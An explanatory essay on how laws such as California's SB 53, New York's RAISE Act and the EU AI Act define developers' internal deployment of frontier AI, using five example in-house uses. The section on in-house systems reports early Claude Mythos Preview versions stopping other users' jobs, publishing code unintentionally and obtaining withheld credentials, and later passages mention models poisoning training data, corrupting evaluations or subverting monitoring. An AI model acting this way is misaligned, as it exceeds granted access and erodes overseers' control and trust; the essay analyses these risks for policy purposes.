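# Legal definitions of internal deployment and where AI research automation begins

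## In-house AI use and what a legal definition has to do

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually give a new model to their own staff weeks or months before releasing it to the public, and they keep some models in-house permanently. Staff use these models to answer questions, write software, and do part of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. This last use is called AI research automation.

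California and New York passed laws in 2025 that place duties on developers for their in-house use of AI, and European Union rules cover at least some of it. Any such law has to define which uses it covers. This is hard because the same model can explain the holiday policy to one employee and launch an experiment for another.

### Before release, and sometimes instead of it

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early example. OpenAI said at launch that it had spent six months working on the model's behaviour, partly using lessons from adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output. It also said that its staff were already using GPT-4 for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but did not say for how long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the in-house period at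 roughly six months, counting internal use and safety testing together. It is unclear how much of that time was spent on testing and how much on ordinary work.

The dates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are more exact. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on testing the model, the company opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. On 26 March a leaked draft revealed that the model existed, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that a small group of early-access customers was helping to test it. Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April, six weeks after the staff release, but withheld it from general sale, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It offered the model to selected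 partners for defensive security work. Under a definition that required exclusively in-house use, Mythos Preview would have stopped qualifying by 26 March at the latest, although Anthropic's staff went on using it.

Other intervals are shorter or less certain. Outside evaluators had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, and Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

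Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best public model, which staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and that insiders are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If the companies did reserve those models for internal use, a law whose duties begin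 at public release would never apply to their strongest models.

### How in-house systems differ from public ones

A public chatbot has content filters, limits on use and training to refuse harmful requests. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that developers relax these safeguards inside the company, where the users are known employees, and that they often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Anthropic confirms that a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview existed during training, but the uses it describes are evaluations, such as a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. There is little public evidence on how often staff use unguarded versions for everyday work.

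Permissions, meaning what a system may read, change, run or spend inside the company, probably matter more. They let a model carry out a bad idea that it could otherwise only suggest in a chat window. Kwon and Casper list permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and connect to other AI systems. Delaney and colleagues add access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), security controls and the software that runs safety evaluations. Employees may also be able to rewrite the standing instructions that govern how a system behaves, which an outside customer can do only within limits.

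Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview with broader permissions and less frequent human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all users' similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version was preparing code for an employee and posted it on a public web page, which the employee had not intended. In several cases early versions obtained passwords or keys that the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with early versions, and judged that in these the model was finishing assigned tasks recklessly, not pursuing a hidden goal. It also admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave those versions to staff. This is the company's own account, but a company has little reason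 to invent such failures, and its monitoring may have missed others.

### Five example uses

Five uses, lettered A to E, cover the range from a simple office tool to a system that runs research by itself.

- Use A is a chat assistant for staff questions. An employee asks about the travel policy or wants an email redrafted, and the assistant replies with text. It takes no action of its own.
- Use B is code completion. The tool proposes the next few lines while an engineer types, and the engineer accepts or rejects each change.
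- Use C is a coding agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with the help of software tools. It works for hours on an assignment, writing and testing code, but a human must approve the result before it merges into the company's shared code.
- Use D is a set of agents that design and run experiments. People set the goal, for example a cheaper way of training a model. The agents decide what to try, spend computing power on it and report what they found.
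- Use E is a set of agents that choose the research directions themselves and start training runs without anyone's approval.

OpenAI's use of GPT-4 in sales and support is near the simple end, though some of it may have gone further than answering staff questions. At the other end, Kwon and Casper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The intern sounds like use D and the researcher comes close to use E, but neither phrase specifies what the system may do without asking permission.

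That detail matters more than the name of the product. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how long their models run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and which uses the company prohibits. This information would distinguish the five uses fairly well. The staff assistant runs for seconds at a time and changes nothing. The coding agent runs for hours and a person checks everything it contributes, while the agents in use E might run for days with no check on important decisions.

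It is less obvious where on this scale AI research automation begins. An engineer who writes training software with code completion gets AI research done faster, so on a broad reading automation begins at use B. On a narrower reading, it begins only when an AI system picks the next experiment, which is use D. Researchers have proposed graded automation levels for the steps in between, and developers have begun to publish figures on how much work they delegate to AI. Identifying the underlying model doesn't show whether a use counts as research automation, because a company can run all five uses on the same model.

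### The parts of a statutory definition

A company can comply with a rule, and a regulator can enforce it, only if both can tell what it covers. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* and adds that when a rule's scope is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, while others unknowingly do too little.

United States chemicals law shows how the parts fit together. The Toxic Substances Control Act forbids anyone to manufacture a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The defined term is "new chemical substance", the trigger (the fact that brings the duty into force) is manufacture, and the duty is to get a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new.

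Many laws also contain a threshold, which is a number or degree below which the rule does not apply, and an exemption, which excludes cases the rule would otherwise cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. A rule on in-house AI with all of these parts might require a frontier developer that uses a frontier model internally, other than for safety testing, to assess the risk of catastrophe and report it. The term "frontier model" contains the threshold, "uses internally" is the trigger, and safety testing is the exemption.

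Small changes in wording can bring whole groups of uses under the rule or take them out. If "releases" replaced "uses internally", the rule would cover none of the five uses. Few legislators would want the exemption to cover "research" instead of safety testing, because the agents in uses D and E do research and would be exempt, while the staff assistant in use A, which answers questions about travel policy, would stay under the rule.

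Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the definition of internal deployment determines whether a large developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk from internal use and report on that risk, by default every three months. It also determines when the developer must review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. In the EU, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including to develop other models.

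### The 10^26 threshold and the frontier developer

The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, counting the additions and multiplications used to train a model. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to do that many.

The figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order imposed reporting requirements on companies that developed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed test. The threshold was 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the most capable models around that time were trained with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. The general threshold was therefore about twice the largest known training run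 and was meant for future models.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and its drafts adjusted it in two ways. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations that year. This would have kept capable models covered as better training methods reduced the computing they needed. The final version dropped that clause and covered a newly trained model only if its training had also cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would eventually have exempted models that passed the computing threshold but cost less than that to train.

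SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep 10^26 training operations as the threshold for a frontier model. A frontier developer is, roughly, a company that trains one. If the company also passes a revenue or spending threshold, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The EU's AI Act sets a comparable threshold at 10^25, but passing it creates only a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

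Legislators like such thresholds because a developer can estimate the number before training starts and an outsider can verify it afterwards. But computing is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The threshold also measures the model rather than the work it does in-house. A staff assistant that runs on a 10^26 model meets the threshold, while agents that start training runs without approval do not if the company built them on a smaller model. The threshold can determine which companies a law covers, but another part of the definition has to distinguish use A from use E.

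### What it would cost to get A or E wrong

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the law's purpose does not require, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that the purpose does require. If any in-house use of a frontier model triggered a reporting duty, the developer would have to report everything, including staff chats, and a regulator would have to find the few entries on autonomous research among many on email drafts.

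Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, leave small, specialised systems out of their proposals for a similar reason. The limited abilities of these systems make severe harm unlikely in most cases, with exceptions such as models that monitor other models. This reasoning applies to a staff assistant only if it runs on a model with limited abilities. An assistant that ran on the company's strongest model, with its safeguards removed, could help an employee plan a cyberattack, and Delaney and colleagues treat such insiders as one of the two main threats from in-house AI. So a law may reasonably leave use A out of its rules on research automation and still need a rule on who may use a model without safeguards.

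Missing use E looks like the more serious mistake. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before public release do little about model theft, misuse by employees, or agents that pursue unintended goals, because all of these can happen while the model is still in-house. Agents that start their own training runs could also affect later models. Delaney and colleagues describe how a misbehaving model could poison training data or corrupt the evaluations meant to catch such problems, with effects that build up over time and are hard to detect.

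The incidents with Mythos Preview are weaker evidence on this point than they may seem, because they arose mostly from tasks that people had set and so are relevant mainly to uses C and D. The case for covering use E rests on what its permissions would allow, and a legislator who wants a record of actual harm before acting will not find one in those incidents. But waiting has a drawback. If a regulator learns of use E only when the next model is released, the agents will already have finished their work on that model.

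## Definitions proposed by policy researchers since 2024

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with academics and civil society groups, published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in 2024. The guidance sorts models by how capable they are and how widely the provider releases them. Its most closed category is for "internal deployments where models are directly integrated into products without public release". Most later researchers have not used the term "internal deployments" in this sense.

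A companion article, Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, compares this arrangement to recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Millions of people see these systems' output, but nobody outside the company can access the models. "Internal" here means that the model stays inside the company, even if its output reaches people outside. A frontier model that ranked a social network's posts would count. None of the five example uses clearly would, since the company has built neither its travel-policy assistant nor its research agents into a product.

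Partnership on AI's checklist for closed models covers security, internal evaluation and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but it has no section on what to do after deployment. The checklist for models that outsiders use through a restricted interface has such a section, covering monitoring, incident reporting and rules for retiring a model. A developer that followed this advice would have had a plan to monitor its customers' use of a model but not its own. The two checklists also use different names for the closed category, "Closed Development" and "Closed Deployment", so Partnership on AI may not have decided whether keeping a model in-house counted as deployment.

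### Possessing, offering and using a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came closer to the present meaning. It defined deployment as internal when it is "for use by the system's developer" and external when the system is released to the public or to private customers. METR wrote of "internal usage" in the same month without defining it, and treated mere possession of a powerful model as a danger in itself. METR reasoned that a company can end the risks of use by stopping the use, but thieves can steal a trained model's weights even if nobody ever runs it.

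These acts can happen days apart. For example, a developer might finish training a model on Monday and open it to staff on Wednesday, and an engineer might first use it for real work on Friday. The risk of theft that worries METR exists from Monday. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage", so it starts on Wednesday even if nobody logs in. Kwon and Casper adopted most of this wording in January 2026, but they distinguish internal deployment from development, when a company has built a tool but not yet put it into operation. They describe a deployed system as "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value", which suggests deployment starts on Friday.

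Wednesday is the easiest of the three days to prove, because Anthropic could name the date on which it opened Mythos Preview to its staff. The first real work with a new model may be hard to tell from hundreds of half-serious trials. "Generating value" is even harder to apply. The agents in use D might spend a month and a lot of computing power on experiments that all fail, and the developer could then argue that they had generated no value. Kwon and Casper probably meant the phrase to describe the typical case, but in a statute it would be a condition that had to be met.

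None of these researchers defines internal deployment as relying on a system. Reliance might be a better guide to how much damage a faulty system could do, since a company that has stopped checking its agents' results is more exposed than one that is still trying them out. But reliance grows gradually, so it would be unclear when a law based on it began to apply to a system.

### Who may have access

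Stix and colleagues add that the system must be available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, this would exclude any system that even one outsider can use, yet they list contractors, government partners, early-access testers and other AI systems among the possible users. The definition and the list are consistent only if "for" means something like "on behalf of", so that outsiders may use the system as long as their use serves the developer. Even then, a government partner with its own purposes does not clearly fit.

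The mention of AI systems as users matters for use E. Agents that run research by themselves may call a model thousands of times without any employee opening it, and a definition that counted only human users might not cover those calls.

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, lists several other definitions in a footnote. One is from *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney, 2025), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It defines "internal models" as systems available only to employees "and perhaps to a few external experts given access by the company". The paper is mainly about the theft, misuse and sabotage of a developer's strongest systems, so it makes sense to start with who has access. A legal definition would have to drop "perhaps" and specify which external experts are allowed access and how many.

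Meta's safety framework, in the same footnote, refers to models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". Whether this includes agency staff presumably depends on how Meta uses the word "personnel". At the other extreme, the researcher Steven Adler equates internal deployment with a company's internal use of AI and sets no condition on who else has the model.

### Model, system or variant

A model, in the narrow sense, is just its trained weights. A system is the model together with the software, instructions and permissions around it. Stix and colleagues define the deployment of systems, as do Kwon and Casper. Apollo Research, which published the paper by Stix and colleagues, restated their definition to cover an "AI model or system" in a 2025 memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*. Charnock and colleagues define only internally deployed models.

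The choice between model and system affects how many things a developer has to account for. If it ran all five example uses on one set of weights, it would have one internally deployed model but probably five internally deployed systems. A regulator who received a report on the model might learn its test scores but not which copy could start a training run. A report on every system would include that information, but the developer would have to add an entry whenever someone changed the tools or instructions.

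Training also produces intermediate versions. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that, late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, it deployed several snapshots "for provisional internal use and evaluation", and that a growing number of staff adopted them. If each snapshot counts as a separate system, and customers received only the finished version, then the snapshots remained exclusive to Anthropic permanently. If the snapshots and the finished version count as one model, exclusivity ended on release day.

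In an April 2026 paper for IAPS, Delaney and colleagues apply "internal use" both to unreleased models and to in-house deployments of public models with "enhanced capabilities, expanded access, or reduced safety filters". The earlier IAPS paper, which Delaney also co-wrote, covered only systems closed to outsiders. The definition probably changed because the later paper is a guide to reporting under laws such as SB 53, which refers to a developer's "internal use of its frontier models" without requiring that the models be unreleased.

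### Any purpose, or only some

Most of the definitions do not specify a purpose. Pistillo calls internal deployment an "umbrella term" for a provider developing a model or system and making it available for use within its own organisation. The provider may use the model in its personnel, legal or research department. It may keep the model in-house for a few weeks or for the model's whole life, and assign it anything from a small self-contained project to, one day, very large parts of the company's work. Pistillo stresses that AI research is only one possible use.

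Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models mainly by purpose, as models that a developer deploys in-house to carry out "privileged tasks". These are tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. The tasks they name are AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. The definition does not depend on whether outsiders also have the model.

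In the table, "any" means that the wording sets no limit on purpose.

| Source | Act | People | Object | Purpose | What the wording leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Building into products | The provider; the public sees only the output | Model | Products | Publicly released models |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Deploying for use | The developer | System | Any | Deployment to the public or private customers |
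| METR | Using; possession is a separate risk | The developer and its employees | Model | Any | No formal definition |
| Stix and colleagues | Making available for access or use | The developing organisation only, though the listed users include some outsiders | System | Any | Systems also available to others |
| Acharya and Delaney | Having access | Employees, perhaps a few outside experts | System | Any | Systems open to anyone else |
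| Apollo Research | Making available for access or use | The provider only | Model or system | Any | Models and systems also available to others |
| Pistillo | Making available for use | The provider | Model or system | Any | Public release, though the exclusive period may be temporary |
| Kwon and Casper | Making available for access and use | The developing organisation only | System | Any | Tools not yet operational; systems available to customers or the public |
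| Delaney and colleagues | Using | Insiders, including contractors | Unreleased model, or public model with more capability, more access or fewer filters | Any | Public models that staff use unchanged |
| Charnock and colleagues | Deploying for privileged tasks | The developer | Model, released or not | Privileged tasks | Other tasks |

### The definitions applied to uses A to E

If a developer runs all five uses on a model it has never released, eight of the ten wordings cover every use, from the staff assistant in use A to the agents in use E that start training runs without approval. The exceptions are Partnership on AI's product category and the privileged tasks of Charnock and colleagues. Stix and colleagues describe a range of uses, from light help with professional work to virtual workers, but count all of them as internal deployment.

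If the developer runs the same five uses on a model it already sells, the definitions that contain "exclusively" or "only" cover none of them on a literal reading. Even use E falls outside these definitions, although the agents have the same permissions as before.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes "Gemini for Google", a real tool close to use B. Google trained this coding assistant on its own data and offers it only to its own staff. The tool fits the exclusive definitions perfectly, while an agent that uses a publicly available model to launch experiments fits them badly, even though it is much closer to what worries the researchers.

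These researchers distinguish among in-house uses, mostly by applying a separate test outside the definition. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage". Stix and colleagues count small tools as internally deployed but leave most of them out of their proposals. Delaney and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house, though the report can generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous model.

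These tests don't reliably separate uses A and E if both run on the same strong model. Counting users may even give the wrong result, because the whole company might use the staff assistant while a team of five runs the research agents. Delaney and colleagues propose that the report describe each model's permissions and oversight, so a regulator could see the difference once the report arrived. A law that imposes duties on use E but not on use A needs a test based on what the system is permitted to do or what work it does.

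Charnock and colleagues' definition includes such a test. Answering questions about travel policy is not a privileged task, and the agents in uses D and E plainly perform privileged tasks. The uses in between are harder to classify. Code completion counts if an engineer is writing training software and the suggestions "materially shape" it. One accepted line hardly does that, but several thousand over a month probably do. The coding agent in use C counts when it works on the training software but probably not when it works on the billing page, so its status can change within an afternoon.

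Charnock and colleagues define a kind of model rather than a kind of use. Once a developer has given a model one privileged task, the model counts as internally deployed, so a staff assistant that runs on the same weights also runs on an internally deployed model. Their proposed disclosures include the kinds of task for which the developer deploys such models, and a literal answer would include routine tasks such as answering staff questions about the travel policy. A drafter could avoid this by attaching the duty to the privileged use instead of the model.

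### A public model that staff also use

A developer's engineers might use a model to write training software six months after the company began selling it. The definitions from Stix and colleagues, Apollo Research, Acharya and Delaney, and Kwon and Casper all exclude this case if "system" means the product that customers buy. But Kwon and Casper's opening example is a version of Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic sells, that can access the company's private code and infrastructure. They must therefore be treating the in-house configuration as a separate system.

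Pistillo's wording is inconsistent about whether internal deployment includes engineers' in-house use of a model that has also been publicly released. His first sentence, about making a model available within the provider, includes this use. His second excludes it by describing a provider that uses the model only internally "instead of publicly releasing" it. He allows for a period of exclusivity that ends with release, but doesn't say in his definition what to call in-house use that continues afterwards.

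Whether Delaney and colleagues' definition covers the engineers' use depends on what they have that customers lack. It excludes the use if they work with the ordinary product under the ordinary filters and the product has no special access to company systems. Charnock and colleagues would include it either way, because writing training software is machine learning engineering. METR's phrase "internal usage" and the wording of the *International AI Safety Report* would also include it, although Charnock and colleagues cite that report as a source of the "exclusively" definition. The report's sentence distinguishing the forms of deployment doesn't contain that word, and it doesn't rule out deploying a system in both ways at once.

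### A contractor with access

A contractor who works under the developer's instructions is an easy case under some of the definitions. Delaney and colleagues count contractors with privileged access as insiders because they can misuse, alter or steal a model much as an employee can. Stix and colleagues include contractors in their list of users. Charnock and colleagues treat a task as privileged regardless of who supervises it, so contractor status hardly matters.

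Acharya and Delaney's wording fits contractors less well. Someone who repairs servers through an agency is not an employee and would not normally be called an "external expert". Kwon and Casper write of use "within the developing organization", which presumably covers a contractor working in the developer's building but less clearly covers a data-labelling firm in another country.

If a statute didn't say whether contractors' use counts as internal, a developer could give one consultant a login and argue that the model was no longer exclusively in-house. A court would probably reject such an obvious evasion. The greater danger is that developers acting in good faith would classify contractors' use differently, some as internal and others as external. A drafter can prevent both problems by expressly mentioning, in the definition, contractors who act on the developer's behalf.

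### A model that a few partners share

Anthropic's staff and selected partners have both had access to Mythos Preview since April 2026. Delaney and colleagues use it as their leading example of an internal model, though they note that Anthropic released it to a small set of partners. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, the partners' access would be external if they count as private customers, while Anthropic's own use would remain internal.

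Definitions based on exclusivity are harder to apply to outside partners. Kwon and Casper contrast internal deployment with making a system available "to customers or the public", and a partner that receives free access for a joint project may be neither. Stix and colleagues allow for government partners and early-access testers, which would cover an outside body that examines the model for the developer. Extending this to a software company that uses the model to find flaws in its own products is a stretch, because that company is working for itself. Acharya and Delaney's "few external experts" could be the partner's security engineers, but a handful of firms might employ hundreds of them.

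Charnock and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining two categories that can overlap. A model is internally deployed if its developer uses it in-house for privileged tasks, and unreleased if it is available exclusively "or near-exclusively" to the developer. Mythos Preview could be both. Charnock and colleagues don't say how many partners can have access before a model is no longer "near-exclusively" available to its developer, and no one else on the list gives a number either.

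### What happens to "exclusively" on release day

The weakness in each of these cases is that a developer can change a model's legal status by a commercial decision, without changing what the model does in-house. Suppose research agents have been choosing experiments and using computing power for two months when the developer starts selling the underlying model. A reporting duty that applied only to models used exclusively in-house would lapse immediately, even though the agents would continue working with the same permissions.

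Charnock and colleagues object to the word "exclusively" for this reason. They argue that the alignment tests, the controls on the model, the company's internal rules and the extent of research automation all matter whether or not customers can buy the same model. The objection is sound for a law on research automation, but those who prefer "exclusively" have at least three replies.

One reply is that a definition based on systems still applies after release. The in-house version, with its looser safeguards and wider permissions, is a different system from the one customers buy, and it remains exclusive to the developer. Kwon and Casper come close to saying this when they note that an internal system's risks can differ substantially from those of an external system built on the same model. The reply works well for uses D and E. But someone has to decide when a configuration has become a separate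 system, and Kwon and Casper explain that this is hard because internal systems call on one another, change the code they depend on and lack stable boundaries. A developer that wanted to avoid a duty could say that its agents were the public product with a few more tools.

Another reply is that users, journalists and independent researchers can examine a released model and report its faults, but not one that stays in-house. Outsiders therefore know least during the exclusive period, which is when a reporting duty would add most. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, saying that unreleased models carry special risks because outsiders struggle to judge what the models can do and hence how much harm a thief could cause. But customers who test a public model learn nothing about the permissions its developer has given it in-house, or how many of its changes to the training software a human checks.

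A defender could also say that "exclusively" refers to a period, after which other rules apply. Pistillo's remark that exclusivity can be temporary is consistent with this reading. This defense would be good if the rules that applied after release also covered in-house use. But people writing rules for customers have little reason to cover a developer's research agents, so a legislator would have to check for that gap before relying on the later rules.

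Simply deleting the word would make the definition too broad, since it would cover any developer whose staff redraft emails with its public chatbot. Delaney and colleagues avoid this by looking at how the in-house version differs from the public one, and Charnock and colleagues by looking at the task. The two approaches give different results when, for example, the personnel department writes job adverts with a "helpful-only" version of a public model. Delaney and colleagues would count this use because the filters are missing. Charnock and colleagues' wording would exclude it unless the same model does privileged work elsewhere, because writing job adverts is not a privileged task. It would be excluded even though an employee could use the tool for something much more harmful.

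If a research team runs experiments with the ordinary public version of a model, Charnock and colleagues' definition applies because the work is AI research. Delaney and colleagues' definition applies only if "expanded access" includes the model's access to company code and computing power. That is a natural reading, since they pay close attention to such permissions elsewhere, but their footnote doesn't say so. A law about research automation would do better to start with the purpose of the use, as Charnock and colleagues do, and add a separate rule for models that staff can use without safeguards. The drafter would still have to define when a tool "materially" shapes research, because a developer could otherwise describe almost any coding assistant as a minor convenience.

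## Which legal verbs reach in-house use: deploy, use, put into service

Legislators have mostly left out the word "exclusively" and attached duties to verbs such as "deploy", "use" and "put into service", so a law can still cover a developer's in-house work after the model goes on sale. But the same verb can cover in-house use in one law and exclude it in another. In California's law, "deploy" refers only to giving outsiders access, so a company whose model is used only by its own staff has not deployed it, though an engineer would probably say it had if they worked with the model every day. Under the EU's AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, which can include the company that built it.

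### "Deploy" in California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model "available to a third party" to run, alter, copy or build into another program. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.

Under this definition, none of the five example uses counts as deployment, however much the company relies on them. This matters most for the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and a large frontier developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report for its "Model 2" as long as it kept that model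 in-house.

SB 53 doesn't define "third party", so it's unclear whether the term covers all contractors and affiliates. A contractor is legally separate from the developer, so on a literal reading the developer deploys its model when it gives a data-labelling firm a login. The exception for development would usually apply here, since labelling data for a model is part of developing it, but it wouldn't cover a contractor who uses the model to run the payroll. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when determining whether a developer is large, but it doesn't settle whether an affiliate is a third party. If a developer's parent company used the model to rank posts on a social network, this could be either deployment or internal use.

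Under California's definition, whether Anthropic had deployed Claude Mythos Preview depends on why it gave outsiders access. If the early-access customers of March 2026 were mainly testing the model, Anthropic had not yet deployed it. It had done so by April, when partners got access to do defensive security work, which is neither developing nor evaluating the model.

Access by outside testers is not deployment, and it may not be internal use, because the testers aren't part of the developer. SB 53 partly covers such access through its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A large developer's published framework must address risks from all four. Including storage also addresses METR's concern that thieves can steal a model even when nobody is running it.

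### California's duties on internal use

SB 53 reaches in-house use through separate provisions, most of which apply only to large frontier developers.

- The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. This includes the risk that a model gets round the developer's oversight.
- The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively".
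- The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months, unless it notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.
- Reports of critical safety incidents, which smaller frontier developers must also file, have to state whether the incident was associated with internal use.

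The public can read the framework but not the summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to them, even among its own staff, and California's public records law doesn't apply to them.

SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so a court would presumably give the words their ordinary meaning. That meaning covers use for any purpose, including engineers writing training software with a model that has been on sale for six months. Internal use may begin slightly later than internal deployment as Stix and colleagues define it, because a model available to staff is not in use until somebody runs it.

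Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report, even without an injury, when a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic would probably not have had to report the incident in which an early version of Mythos Preview stopped other users' evaluation jobs, because it injured nobody and the company attributed it to recklessness.

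### New York and Illinois

Pozza, Scott and White report that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, which the legislature passed as an amendment the following March. They give 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended version as closer to California's law. As in California's law, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, and internal use has its own rules, which a large developer must include in its published framework.

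New York also uses verbs that can apply without outside users. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* adds that a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure filing. A large frontier developer that develops or runs a model in New York therefore needs the filing even if it never releases the model.

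Kwon and Casper observe that the registration filing identifies developers but not their internal systems, though California has no registration at all. They also see the act's restriction to New York as a limit on its coverage. If an engineer in Manhattan directs research agents that run on servers in Texas, the agents arguably operate "in part" in New York because their instructions come from there. The argument would be much weaker if the whole team were in San Francisco.

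Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states' laws. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). As in California, incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

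The Illinois and California definitions of "deploy" differ in one respect. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the engrossed version that its first chamber passed, begins its list of excluded purposes with "researching", while California's list contains only developing and evaluating. The exclusion concerns access given to a third party, so it would let a university study a model without the model counting as deployed. It would not exempt the developer's own research agents in uses D and E, which would still count as internal use.

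Some state legislation, such as Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems as first passed, defines "deploy" as "use", so a company can deploy a system that no outsider sees.

### A federal bill that stops at release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. It limits "deploy" to release outside the developer's custody and has no separate provision on internal use. Kwon and Casper conclude that its enforcement applies only to systems released externally. A company could put its strongest model to all five example uses for years without "deploying" it under the bill.

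This fits badly with the bill's purpose. Kwon and Casper point out that the evaluations the bill would set up are meant to look for scheming and loss of control, and that these risks are most likely to appear where systems have wide permissions and little outside scrutiny. The bill lets regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would need to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a system that stays in-house.

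A supporter of S. 2938 could answer that release is a clear event and that an evaluation at release would examine the same model the company had been using. That argument holds for models the company eventually sells, but it doesn't address harm that occurs before the sale or models the company keeps in-house.

### "Internally utilize" in the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July as H.R. 9925. Its definition of "deploy" is nearly the same as California's, including the exception for developing or evaluating a model. Several other parts of the bill cover in-house use.

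A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model and "whether to internally utilize" it. The word "extensively" doesn't appear, so even light use requires a decision. The developer must also send the Department of Commerce a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule that the department accepts. In California, the developer can set any other reasonable schedule itself. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file, and the penalty is $10,000 a day.

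Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards. The bill expressly extends these assessments to risks from internal use. The assessor would have to report at least every six months.

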